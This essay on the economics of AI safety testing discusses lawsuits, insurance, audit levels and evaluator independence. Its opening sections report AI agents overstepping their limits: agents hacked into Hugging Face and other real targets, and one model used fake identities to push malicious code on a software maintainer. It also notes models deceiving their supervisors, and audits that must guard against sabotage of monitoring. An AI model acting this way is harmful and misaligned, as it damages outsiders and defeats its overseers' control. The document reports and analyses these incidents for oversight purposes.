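The courts may move some of the cost to OpenAI. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes a September suit that OpenAI calls meritless. California's November suit asks for more. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost, and to pay $2,500 for each violation of the law. The state alleges that OpenAI has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 such cases as one violation each, the penalties would be $200,000, far less than the investigation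 cost, although courts can count violations in other ways. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices at issue, which could be much more expensive. OpenAI says California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

A few outsiders benefited. The agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a product that many companies use to manage software packages. OpenAI reported this flaw and others to the vendor, JFrog, and everyone who installs the repaired version is safer. Willison (2026) counted eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in that version's release notes.

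### The British test

Two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, a government tester had a similar failure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

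In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and only because people were alert. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July and shut it down within an hour.

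AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not escaped from anything. It had also turned off the developers' filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by permitted means. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

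The maintainer and other people the agent contacted spent time on a test they had not agreed to join, and GitHub, which hosts the project, had to help clean up. British taxpayers are paying for AISI's investigation and for an audit of its past tests. AISI has no model to sell and no release date to meet, so commercial pressure can't fully explain such accidents. A public body can also underestimate a risk that falls mainly on other people.

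Responsibility is harder to assign when one organisation builds a test and another runs it. Anthropic found four incidents of its own, all in hacking tests that the same outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. Anthropic later searched its records and found no other cases as serious.

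### Safer tests cost more

After the break-in, OpenAI (2026) introduced strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". Its longer-term plan covers containment, monitoring, the models' own behaviour and how staff respond to incidents. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. It is also adding monitors that can block an agent's actions during a test, and checks to confirm that each task can be solved in the intended way.

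These measures make tests more expensive, and some may make them less informative. A real attacker has internet access, so a test without it may understate what a model can do. AISI hopes that finer network controls will keep its exercises realistic.

Testers may still buy too little protection, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one in every 1,000 rounds of hacking tests causes $20 million of damage to outsiders, an average of $20,000 a round. That is more than five times the estimated $3,550 cost of running a model through the British institute's hacking suite. Containment that costs $5,000 a round and halves the risk would save outsiders an average of $10,000 a round, so it is worth buying. But a tester that never pays for the damage would save $5,000 a round by going without it.

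Outsiders also need to find out when something has gone wrong. OpenAI and AISI published detailed accounts, and OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee investigate on its premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had already recommended a system for reporting harmful AI incidents, because even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent all of them. If testers had to report their accidents too, others could avoid repeating the same mistakes.

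Saving money on a test can easily put other people at risk. Axios reported an example soon after the break-in. When Chris Canal of EquiStamp brought up the cost of buying unpublished software flaws for a harder hacking test, one frontier developer told him not to worry, because its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet.

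## Will customers, insurers and investors pay for proof of safety?

A developer could earn back the cost of a careful test if buyers paid more for a model that had passed one. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument implying that sellers will prove their products' quality even when no law requires it, because buyers assume the worst about a seller who stays silent.

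### Why silence should look bad

In a simple hypothetical market, quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay $1 for each point of quality they expect. Every seller knows its own quality and can prove it for free. If no seller does, every product sells for $50, because buyers expect average quality. A seller with a quality of 90 would earn $40 more by publishing its proof, so it does, and so does every other seller above 50. The remaining sellers have an average quality of 25, so buyers will pay them only $25. Those above 25 then disclose too, and the price for the rest falls to $12.50. This continues until all but the very worst have disclosed, a process economists call unraveling.

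If disclosure costs money, sellers below a certain quality stay silent. Suppose disclosure costs $10 and product quality, measured by what buyers would pay, is spread evenly from $0 to $100. Let t be the quality at which a seller earns the same either way. This seller earns t − 10 by disclosing and t/2, the average quality of the silent sellers, by staying silent. The two are equal at t = 20, so sellers below $20 stay silent and their products sell for $10. The cutoff is twice the cost of disclosure, so 60 percent of sellers would stay silent if disclosure cost $30, and all of them would at $50 or more.

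Sellers can also hide among those who never ran a test. Suppose disclosure is free again, but a share q of sellers have no result, and buyers can't tell them from sellers with a bad one. The seller at the cutoff must earn as much from disclosure as from silence, which pays the average quality of everyone who is silent. With the cutoff x written as a fraction of 100,

x = [q/2 + (1 − q)x²/2] / [q + (1 − q)x],

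which simplifies to x = √q/(1 + √q). If a quarter of sellers never tested, the cutoff is 33. Half of all sellers are then silent, and half of those know that their product scores below 33. An AI developer can hide a bad result in the same way, provided its customers find it believable that it skipped the test.

### Which of the conditions hold for AI models

*Quality Disclosure and Certification: Theory and Practice*, a 2010 review by the economists David Dranove and Ginger Zhe Jin, lists eight conditions for complete "unraveling", in which all sellers except possibly the worst voluntarily disclose their quality. The market for frontier models doesn't fully meet any of them.

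| Condition | Frontier models |
|---|---|
| Quality has one clear dimension | No. A model can refuse to help with weapons and still deceive its users |
| Sellers know their own quality and buyers don't | Partly. Developers know more than buyers, but their tests miss things |
| Disclosure is free | No. A published result can help rivals or turn up in a lawsuit |
| Sellers don't act strategically towards one another | No. A few developers watch each other closely |
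| Buyers will pay for any improvement | Doubtful. Much of the possible harm falls on other people |
| Buyers all want the same thing | No. Some security teams want fewer refusals |
| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Doubtful. Many may not notice a missing test |
| Buyers know how quality varies across the market | No. Many risks have no agreed measure |

When some buyers misread silence, fewer sellers disclose, just as when disclosure costs money. Suppose that a quarter of buyers assume a silent seller is average, and that the price reflects the average of all buyers' expectations. The cutoff is then 20, the same as when disclosure cost $10. A company that picks a model for its coding ability may never read the system card or notice what it leaves out.

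Disclosure by one seller can also frighten customers away from the whole industry. According to the review, this is why no cigarette maker wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others. A developer that advertised its model as the hardest to turn into a weapon would have a similar problem.

Sellers often don't disclose their quality voluntarily. Many American producers of fattier salad dressings left the fat content off the label until a law required it, and the fattiest dressings then lost sales. Only half of health maintenance organisations, a type of American health insurer, voluntarily disclosed their quality through a national assessment body. Some of the others were assessed but told the body not to publish their results under their names, so the cost of assessment can't be the main reason for their silence. These are much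 easier cases than AI. Fat content, for example, is a single number that a laboratory can measure cheaply.

### How much a certifier reveals

Buyers may not trust what a seller publishes about itself, so sellers often pay a certifier to vouch for them. But in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999), the economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed that, under certain assumptions, a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

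The same imaginary market shows why. Suppose the certifier publishes each seller's exact quality for a fee. The fee works like a cost of disclosure, so only sellers whose product is worth more than twice the fee will buy. The certifier earns the most by charging $25. Half the sellers then buy, which brings in an average of $12.50 per seller in the market. Now suppose the certifier sells the same "pass" for $49 to every seller whose product is worth more than zero, and buyers assume that a product without a pass is worthless. Every seller buys the pass, so buyers learn nothing from it and pay the average value of $50 for each product. Each seller keeps $1, and the certifier earns almost four times as much as it did by publishing exact quality.

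Voluntary certificates often show only that a product has passed. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on how certifiers inform the public, notes that Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical goods, typically keeps exact results confidential and discloses only that a product passed. America's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance has met a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives figures. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) find that pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose their own test and can keep the outcome to themselves, and that a planner could make such a market work better by raising the pass mark.

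Lizzeri's result takes quality as given, but a developer can make its model safer. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that a certifier then has to reveal more, because a certificate that everyone gets gives nobody a reason to improve. A pass mark encourages safety work only up to the mark, so the level the certifier chooses matters a great deal.

In Lizzeri's model, competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, because sellers of good products can go to whichever certifier reveals the most. But competition also lets sellers shop for a favorable report. Suppose a model's true score is 50 and each certifier, honestly but imprecisely, reports 40, 50 or 60 with equal probability. A developer that hires three and publishes only the best report will show an average of 56.7, even though every certifier is unbiased. Requiring developers to name every evaluator they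 hire would remove most of this advantage.

A certificate that is too easy to get can be worse than none. One study in Dranove and Jin's review found that websites with a "trust" seal from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without one, because TRUSTe gave out seals with little checking.

### What developers publish

Frontier developers disclose more than Lizzeri's certifier would. Their system cards contain scores on many tests and some embarrassing findings, such as Mythos 5.1's readiness to say things it knew were false. But the conclusions that determine a model's safeguards are less detailed, and usually cover only whether the model has crossed a danger threshold.

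Reporting is much thinner on social impacts. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* scored the 186 reports that developers released with their models on seven topics. A report got 0 for a topic it left out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it. The paper also scored 248 later sources the same way, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

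Part of this gap comes from how the researchers found their material. They searched for outside studies by topic, so a study of bias was in the sample because it covered bias, while a release report scored zero for each subject it didn't mention. The differences between topics are therefore more informative. These are the average scores of four large developers' own reports:

| Developer | Sensitive content | Bias | Environment | Data and moderation labour |
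|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.67 |
| Meta | 1.75 | 1.50 | 2.75 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1.29 | 1.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Anthropic | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0 | 0 |

Sensitive content, such as hate speech, gets the most consistent coverage. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (about 8 percent) mentioned the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. The average environmental score fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. Developers had reported environmental figures before, so they evidently could have continued.

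The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that build models. One, from a company, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said toxic content gets attention because business customers worry about their reputations. A third said the environment had become a touchy subject, and companies that don't want to look bad "just don't report anything". If that is right, developers expect a bad figure to hurt them more than silence does, the opposite of what Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies. Ten interviews are too few to show how common this view is, and the study left out tests for dangerous capabilities, which developers report on far more.

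### When an alarming result is good publicity

Developers may have a commercial reason to publish some frightening results. Leicht argued in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, that a warning about a model's dangerous skills also advertises how capable it is. If a test shows that a model might help attackers break into computers, customers learn that it is good with computers. Developers can promote such findings through what they put in a system card and whom they allow to test. The press also rewards evaluators for such findings. In Leicht's view, "the headline is almost as good with 1% as with 50%", so evaluators have little reason to measure carefully how often a model misbehaves.

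Leicht worried that this would discredit testing. Critics could dismiss evaluators as part of the developers' marketing, and if developers kept releasing models despite alarming results, people would get used to ignoring those results.

The argument fits tests of hacking skills best, because OpenAI sells cyber-defence and customers could also see from the alarming tests of Astra what they might buy. It is also consistent with developers' silence about bias and the environment, since a poor result there embarrasses the developer without making its model look capable.

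But publicity can't explain everything developers publish. OpenAI's account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face may have made the agents look capable, but it also made the company look careless, and California then used one of OpenAI's reports against it in court. OpenAI also delayed Astra, and Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. Both decisions reduced sales, and they weaken Leicht's complaint that alarming results have no effect on releases. Publicity probably has more influence on which results developers emphasise than on whether they run the tests, and a result can be true even if it helps sales.

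### Business customers

Customers paying for proof of safety through a model's price avoids some of the free-riding that keeps beneficiaries from funding tests. A bank can use a published test result for free, but it has to pay the developer to use the model. Suppose 10,000 business customers each spend $100,000 a year on a model and would pay 1 percent more if someone trustworthy had audited it. The developer would receive an extra $10 million a year, enough for several thorough audits, without any customer having to organise the others.

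Brundage and colleagues hope that customers will pay for proof of safety. They argue that an audit would save buyers from having to examine a model themselves. It would also give a buyer evidence that it had taken reasonable care if something later went wrong, which is valuable while courts have not settled what care the law requires. These benefits should appeal most to hospitals, banks and other buyers with strict legal duties and few AI specialists.

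These are reasons why customers might want audits, but the paper offers little evidence that they already insist on them. It recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. It also describes the amount of demand from business customers, insurers and investors as uncertain. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists companies' procurement policies among the things his institute wants to change.

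Customers mostly pay for protection in their own use of AI. Apollo Research's monitor for coding agents is aimed at this market. Leicht similarly distinguishes assurance services for a narrow set of commercial risks, which the market supports, from safety evaluations, which need political support. A bank will pay to find out whether an assistant leaks its files, but has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen.

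Customers also can't influence some developers. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., which does not prioritize selling products. Customers can't reward it for an audit or punish it for refusing one.

### Insurers

Insurers pay for accidents, so they have an interest in preventing them. In 1894, an association of American fire insurers set up the bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment for a fee.

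In 2026, many insurers were trying to avoid AI risk rather than measure it. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three standard exclusions for generative AI from ISO, a supplier of policy wording to American insurers:

- The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, from a company's general liability policy.
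- A narrower version removes only personal and advertising injury.
- The third removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work.

Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler in July that more and more insurers were filing with state regulators to use this wording. Nobody would know how many had adopted it until policies came up for renewal.

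In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies didn't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most policyholders hadn't checked, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally said that insurers were removing AI cover from policies faster than they were adding it, and that most companies had not bought AI-specific cover. Her company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in the gap she describes.

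An insurer can exclude a risk without testing anything, but to sell cover at a sensible price it needs some way to tell safer models from riskier ones. Suppose 500 firms use model A, with expected claims of $10,000 a year each, and 500 use model B, with expected claims of $30,000. An insurer that can't tell the models apart would have to charge everyone at least $20,000. If the users of A are willing to pay only $15,000, they leave, and the premium rises to $30,000 for those who remain. Auditing both models at $500,000 each would cost $1 million. The insurer could then offer the users of A a price they accept, and together they value that cover at up to $2.5 million a year more than their expected claims.

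Brundage and colleagues cite a standard proposed by the AI Underwriting Company as an example of how insurers could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. Two of the paper's authors work for the company, which also gives money to AVERI. A proposed standard is also weaker evidence of demand than many policies sold on those terms would be.

Audits do less to solve the problem of many claims at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If their accidents are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will face more than 20 claims less than once in 500 years. If the firms all depend on the same model and a single flaw would affect them all, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer now has a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion. An audit that halves the chance of a flaw halves the expected cost,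 but the insurer still needs to be able to pay $1 billion. For a small insurer, excluding such claims from coverage may be the only sensible choice.

Brundage and colleagues accept a version of this limit. They expect insurance to help mainly with the ordinary risks of using AI, rather than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They also want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions, since a company that knows it has no cover has a stronger reason to ask for an audited model or buy a specialised policy. The recent exclusions could create demand for audits later, even though they show little demand from insurers now.

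### Investors and boards

An investor who owns shares only in the developer has the same financial reasons to want tests as the developer. An investor with shares in many companies also loses money when the developer's model harms the other companies. In the earlier invented example, a flaw costs the developer $400 million and everyone else $3.6 billion. If a quarter of that external harm falls on companies in the investor's portfolio, and the investor owns 1 percent of the developer and of each of these companies, it loses $13 million, compared with $4 million if it owned only the developer's shares. With the other numbers unchanged, the best testing period for this investor is about 3.7 weeks, compared with 1.4 for an investor who owns only the developer's shares and 6.0 for society.

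Large pension and index funds each own too little of a developer to gain much from campaigning for longer tests, and they would have trouble judging whether the tests were any good. Brundage and colleagues report growing interest in AI risks among investors, and Brundage hopes safety and security will become part of the checks investors make before they buy. Investors have been more visible in funding companies that sell testing, as the venture firm 50Y did with Apollo Research, than in requiring tests before they invest in a developer.

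A board of directors depends on managers for information about the managers' own decisions, so an unredacted audit report could be worth paying for even if the public never saw it. But if the board receives a written warning and approves a model's release anyway, the warning may later be used as evidence against the directors in a lawsuit, so some directors might prefer not to commission an audit.

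### What an audit would involve

Customers, insurers and directors need different amounts of certainty, so Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The level measures how confident an auditor is in its conclusion, not whether the conclusion is favorable, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What could still escape notice | Rough price |
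|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an external interface, its reasoning, some internal documents and interviews | Gaps between policy and practice, undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
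| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, the right to examine any system or decision, continuous monitoring | Sabotage of the monitoring itself, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Checks on the hardware, tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

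At level 1, the auditor mostly takes the company's statements on trust. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers get. At level 3, the auditor would count the company's use of computing power to look for large undisclosed training runs. At level 4, the auditor assumes that the company may be actively trying to deceive it. The paper suggests that audits at this level might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

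The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it estimated that level 2 would be ready by the middle of the year and that, if serious investment began soon, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. Apollo's four-month assignment at OpenAI is long enough for level 2, but it concentrates on one kind of misbehaviour. A level 2 audit would also examine the company's wider practices.

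The paper gives these price estimates "with very high uncertainty", and confidential contracts hide most real fees. The estimates are at least consistent with what specialists cost. At AVERI's budget of about $464,000 per person per year, a level 1 audit would pay for 8 to 16 months of one person's work. A level 3 audit at $5 million a year would cost a developer with $10 billion in annual sales 0.05 percent of that revenue. A small developer would find it much harder to afford, but might have the most to gain. Dranove and Jin's review mentions the common view that good scores in Consumer Reports helped Japanese carmakers win American customers in the 1970s.

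### Who could carry it out

Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to come from specialised AI evaluators, law and accounting firms, companies that test computer security, and government bodies. Some established firms are already taking an interest. Accenture is one of Anthropic's evaluators, and an employee of UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, co-wrote the paper. Large firms know how to manage confidential work for many clients, but they need AI specialists to do the testing. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that a lead auditor could hire subcontractors for subjects such as biology and computer security.

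The frontier market alone may be too small to attract many auditors. If ten developers each bought a $1 million audit every year, total revenue would be $10 million, enough to employ about 22 people at AVERI's cost per head. At $5 million per audit, it would still support only about 108. Laws such as the one in Illinois will add customers, and auditors could also sell to the far larger number of companies that build products on frontier models.

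Finding even 22 suitable people could be difficult. Many experts in frontier AI hold shares in the companies that an auditor would examine, and Brundage and colleagues argue that a lead auditor should own none in the company being audited. A researcher who left a developer to audit it would have to give up those shares and a job in what they call a "lucrative industry". Low government pay makes recruitment harder still, which is one reason they want auditors to be supervised by a non-profit body that can pay more than the civil service. They also propose formal qualifications, and extra training for academics, who have many of the technical skills and might welcome the income.

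Rapid growth in auditing could lower standards. Brundage wants enough demand to build up the field, but worries that auditors might rush out many poor audits to meet deadlines and make a profit. Buyers who can't tell a good audit from a bad one will tend to choose the cheaper one, and their audits could resemble TRUSTe's seals.

Legal risk may also keep good auditors away from the companies that most need them. Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 from an engagement and has a 1 percent chance of facing a $100 million claim, either from victims of a danger it missed or from a developer whose share price fell after a critical report. The expected cost is $1 million, twice the fee. Without legal protection, the auditor would do better to take on the safest developers and turn down the riskiest. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors who follow good practice, with limits so that victims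 can still sue someone.

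## Can an evaluator be independent of the company it depends on?

An outside evaluator may depend on the developer whose model it tests for fees, compute credits, access to models and permission to publish. An evaluator that refuses fees can still depend on the developer for the rest. Each kind of dependence gives the evaluator a reason to describe results gently, which it can do without lying because there are usually several honest ways to describe a result. If a model deceived its supervisors in 6 of 200 runs, a report could call this "repeated deception" or "a low rate of deception (3 percent)".

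Let V be what an evaluator expects to gain from future work with the developer, and f the fall in its chance of keeping that work if it chooses the stronger wording. Let R be the cost to its reputation if outsiders find out that it softened a result, and q the chance that they do. The milder wording then pays when

fV > qR.

Suppose, for illustration, that V is $2 million and f is 20 percent. The stronger wording then costs the evaluator $400,000 on average. If being caught softening the wording would cost it $5 million, softening pays unless outsiders have at least an 8 percent chance of noticing. V need not be money. For an evaluator funded by donations, it may be the chance to test the next unreleased model.

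Few evaluators would make this calculation, but the pressure can make the field more lenient even if no evaluator changes how it writes. If five strict and five lenient evaluators start out, and each year a strict one has an 80 percent chance of staying in business and a lenient one 95 percent, then after five years lenient evaluators will, on average, make up about 70 percent of the survivors.

### How each kind of dependence can soften a finding

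Fees create the most obvious conflict of interest. Even if the fee for one test is fixed, the developer decides whether to hire the evaluator again, so the evaluator may favor the developer on close calls, such as whether a model sabotaged a task or merely failed at it.

Compute credits limit how thoroughly an evaluator can test a model. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs. A tester would need about 300 runs to be fairly sure of seeing the misbehavior. If its credits run out after 100, there is a 37 percent chance that it will see none and truthfully report that. At $10 a run, the other 200 runs would cost $2,000, which most evaluators could find elsewhere, but they can buy extra runs only if the model is on sale.

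An evaluator can't study some of the most serious risks without access to a company's internal models and records. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like those behind the Hugging Face break-in, because those problems arose much earlier in development. But an evaluator that wants access to the developer's next model has a reason not to press too hard for records the developer would rather keep private.

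A developer that controls publication can distort the public record even if every published report is accurate. If 20 of 100 tests find a serious problem, and developers block half of those 20 reports but none of the others, only 11 percent of the 90 published reports describe a serious problem, compared with 20 percent of all reports. Evaluators may also leave out anything they expect the developer to reject. The damage is smaller if evaluators can announce that a developer blocked a report, because readers can then count the missing reports.

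### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid its auditors

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

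The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system. The rest went on hiring auditors as before. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of the plants and repeated some of the measurements.
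- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these re-checks.

The re-checks also showed that under the old system, auditors chosen by the plants missed most of the plants that broke the limit for particles in smoke. They reported that 7 percent of plants were over the limit, when 59 percent were. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit, where honest measurements would not have clustered.

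Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one. Since these were the same people, the improvement came from different incentives rather than more honest auditors.

The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of regulatory action once the regulator received accurate reports.

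Random assignment brought f in the inequality close to zero, because an auditor could no longer win work by pleasing a plant. The re-checks raised q. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Central payment might have done much less without the re-checks.

The experiment partly applies to AI. A developer that hires its own evaluator has the same kind of influence as a plant that hires its own auditor. Repeating a test should be easier with AI, since a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, while smoke from a chimney changes from day to day. But a second evaluator needs the developer's permission to use that copy, and an evaluator testing for scheming has no legal limit to compare its result with.

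Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and a regulator that could punish them. With only a handful of frontier developers and a few specialised evaluators, it would be hard to assign evaluators at random, and an honest report may have less effect if nobody has the power to act on it. Gujarat's auditors were faking results on a large scale. No comparable faking has come to light among AI evaluators, so a similar reform would probably have less to correct.

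### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They once sold their ratings to investors but later began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Two leading agencies made this change at different times, Moody's in 1970 and S&P in 1974. So for almost four years, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P for ratings of many of the same bonds.

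*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did on average. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where its conflict of interest was greater, either because it could expect larger fees or because the bond was of lower quality. This pattern fits bias better than a general improvement in S&P's information, which could have happened if companies shared more with an agency they were paying. The rise doesn't prove bias, since S&P might have been too harsh before. The study also covers one change at one agency, with no random assignment, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the Gujarat experiment.

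In other ways the rating agencies are a closer match for AI evaluators, because both make difficult judgments about future risk and both need a good reputation. S&P's reputation was decades old when issuers began to pay, but it evidently did not stop the agency's ratings from rising. This result supports evaluators that refuse fees, but gives less reason to think that refusing them is enough. An agency could rate a company from its published accounts, whereas an AI evaluator can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

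### OpenAI's fees and contract clauses

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, free or subsidised use of its models, or both. It also says that some assessors decline and that no payment depends on the result of an assessment.

That last rule removes the crudest incentive, a bonus for a clean report, but not the hope of another contract. S&P's ratings rose most where it could expect larger fees, and an evaluator can also anticipate future fees.

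The post also prints extracts from OpenAI's agreements with the assessors who test models before release. In one of them, the evaluator keeps the right to use its work for research and academic publication, provided that the use is not commercial, that it does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without permission, and that the evaluator submits the work to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure".

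The definition of confidential information broadens these conditions. It includes the outputs of any model that is not yet public when the evaluator wants to publish, and any work the evaluator produced using such a model. It also covers "versions and snapshots", so a snapshot that the evaluator tested in July can remain confidential even if the public gets the final model in August. The same applies to a helpful-only version, which developers don't normally release.

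Another extract also makes the terms of the agreement confidential. An evaluator bound by that clause alone could not tell readers about the restrictions on its report. OpenAI chose to publish the extracts, which let outsiders see how restrictive its contracts could be.

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy, but the printed clause does not limit it to those reasons for refusing approval. In practice, OpenAI has approved detailed reports, including METR's on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5. Another, more permissive extract lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on the public version of a model without approval. Under the same extract, most information other than trade secrets stops being confidential after two years. By then a model may no longer be in use, and a warning about it would come too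 late to protect its users.

Some outside work depends even more on what the developer supplies. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model with openly published weights, it wanted to know how dangerous someone could make the model by training it further. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked them to review its methods and results instead. OpenAI recorded which of the reviewers' suggestions it had adopted and why it rejected the others, so readers could see where the reviewers and the company disagreed.

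OpenAI published further principles in September 2026. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they give the company time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it also lets the developer announce the problem and the solution together, which makes the news less alarming.

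### What non-profit evaluators refuse and accept

METR refuses developers' money but uses their free tokens. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI similarly turns down cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. AVERI promotes audits and has also worked on at least one. When someone asked whether Google DeepMind had paid for that audit, Brundage replied that AVERI had taken no compensation.

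Credits from six companies create less dependence than the same amount from one, since AVERI could lose a single supplier and carry on. The credits also can only be used to run models, so they can't pay anyone's salary. But an evaluator that plans its research around free credits would have to raise money or do less research if a developer withdrew them.

METR commits to reducing its conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments of companies. Some of these conflicts are personal. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR as saying that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some staff from AI developers. Refusing fees doesn't prevent friendships, which will be common in a small field where people often change employers.

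For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR agreed to let the four developers approve which non-public information it could disclose. METR first examined their internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and wrote a private report for each company. It wrote the public report after the companies had approved the disclosures.

These terms gave METR access to material that no outsider could otherwise have seen and let the companies control how much of it the public saw. If a company can also read its private report and then withdraw from such an exercise without public notice, readers can't tell whether an absent company disliked its results or never took part. The companies that remain will look better on average than the full group. An evaluator can prevent this by naming every company that starts, but some companies might then refuse to start.

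### Working inside the developer

After the Hugging Face break-in, developers promised outsiders much deeper access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Anthropic admitted six METR staff in October. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors and said these met its commitments under the White House accord.

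| Assessor | Pay | Access | Redaction | Publication | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No fee. Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Employee-like, for six people | Anthropic can remove non-public information | No veto over METR's reports | METR can tell the public if redactions affected its findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo usually charges a market-rate fee | Selected models, snapshots, training data and approved staff, for four months | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Two public reports | OpenAI's dispute procedure |
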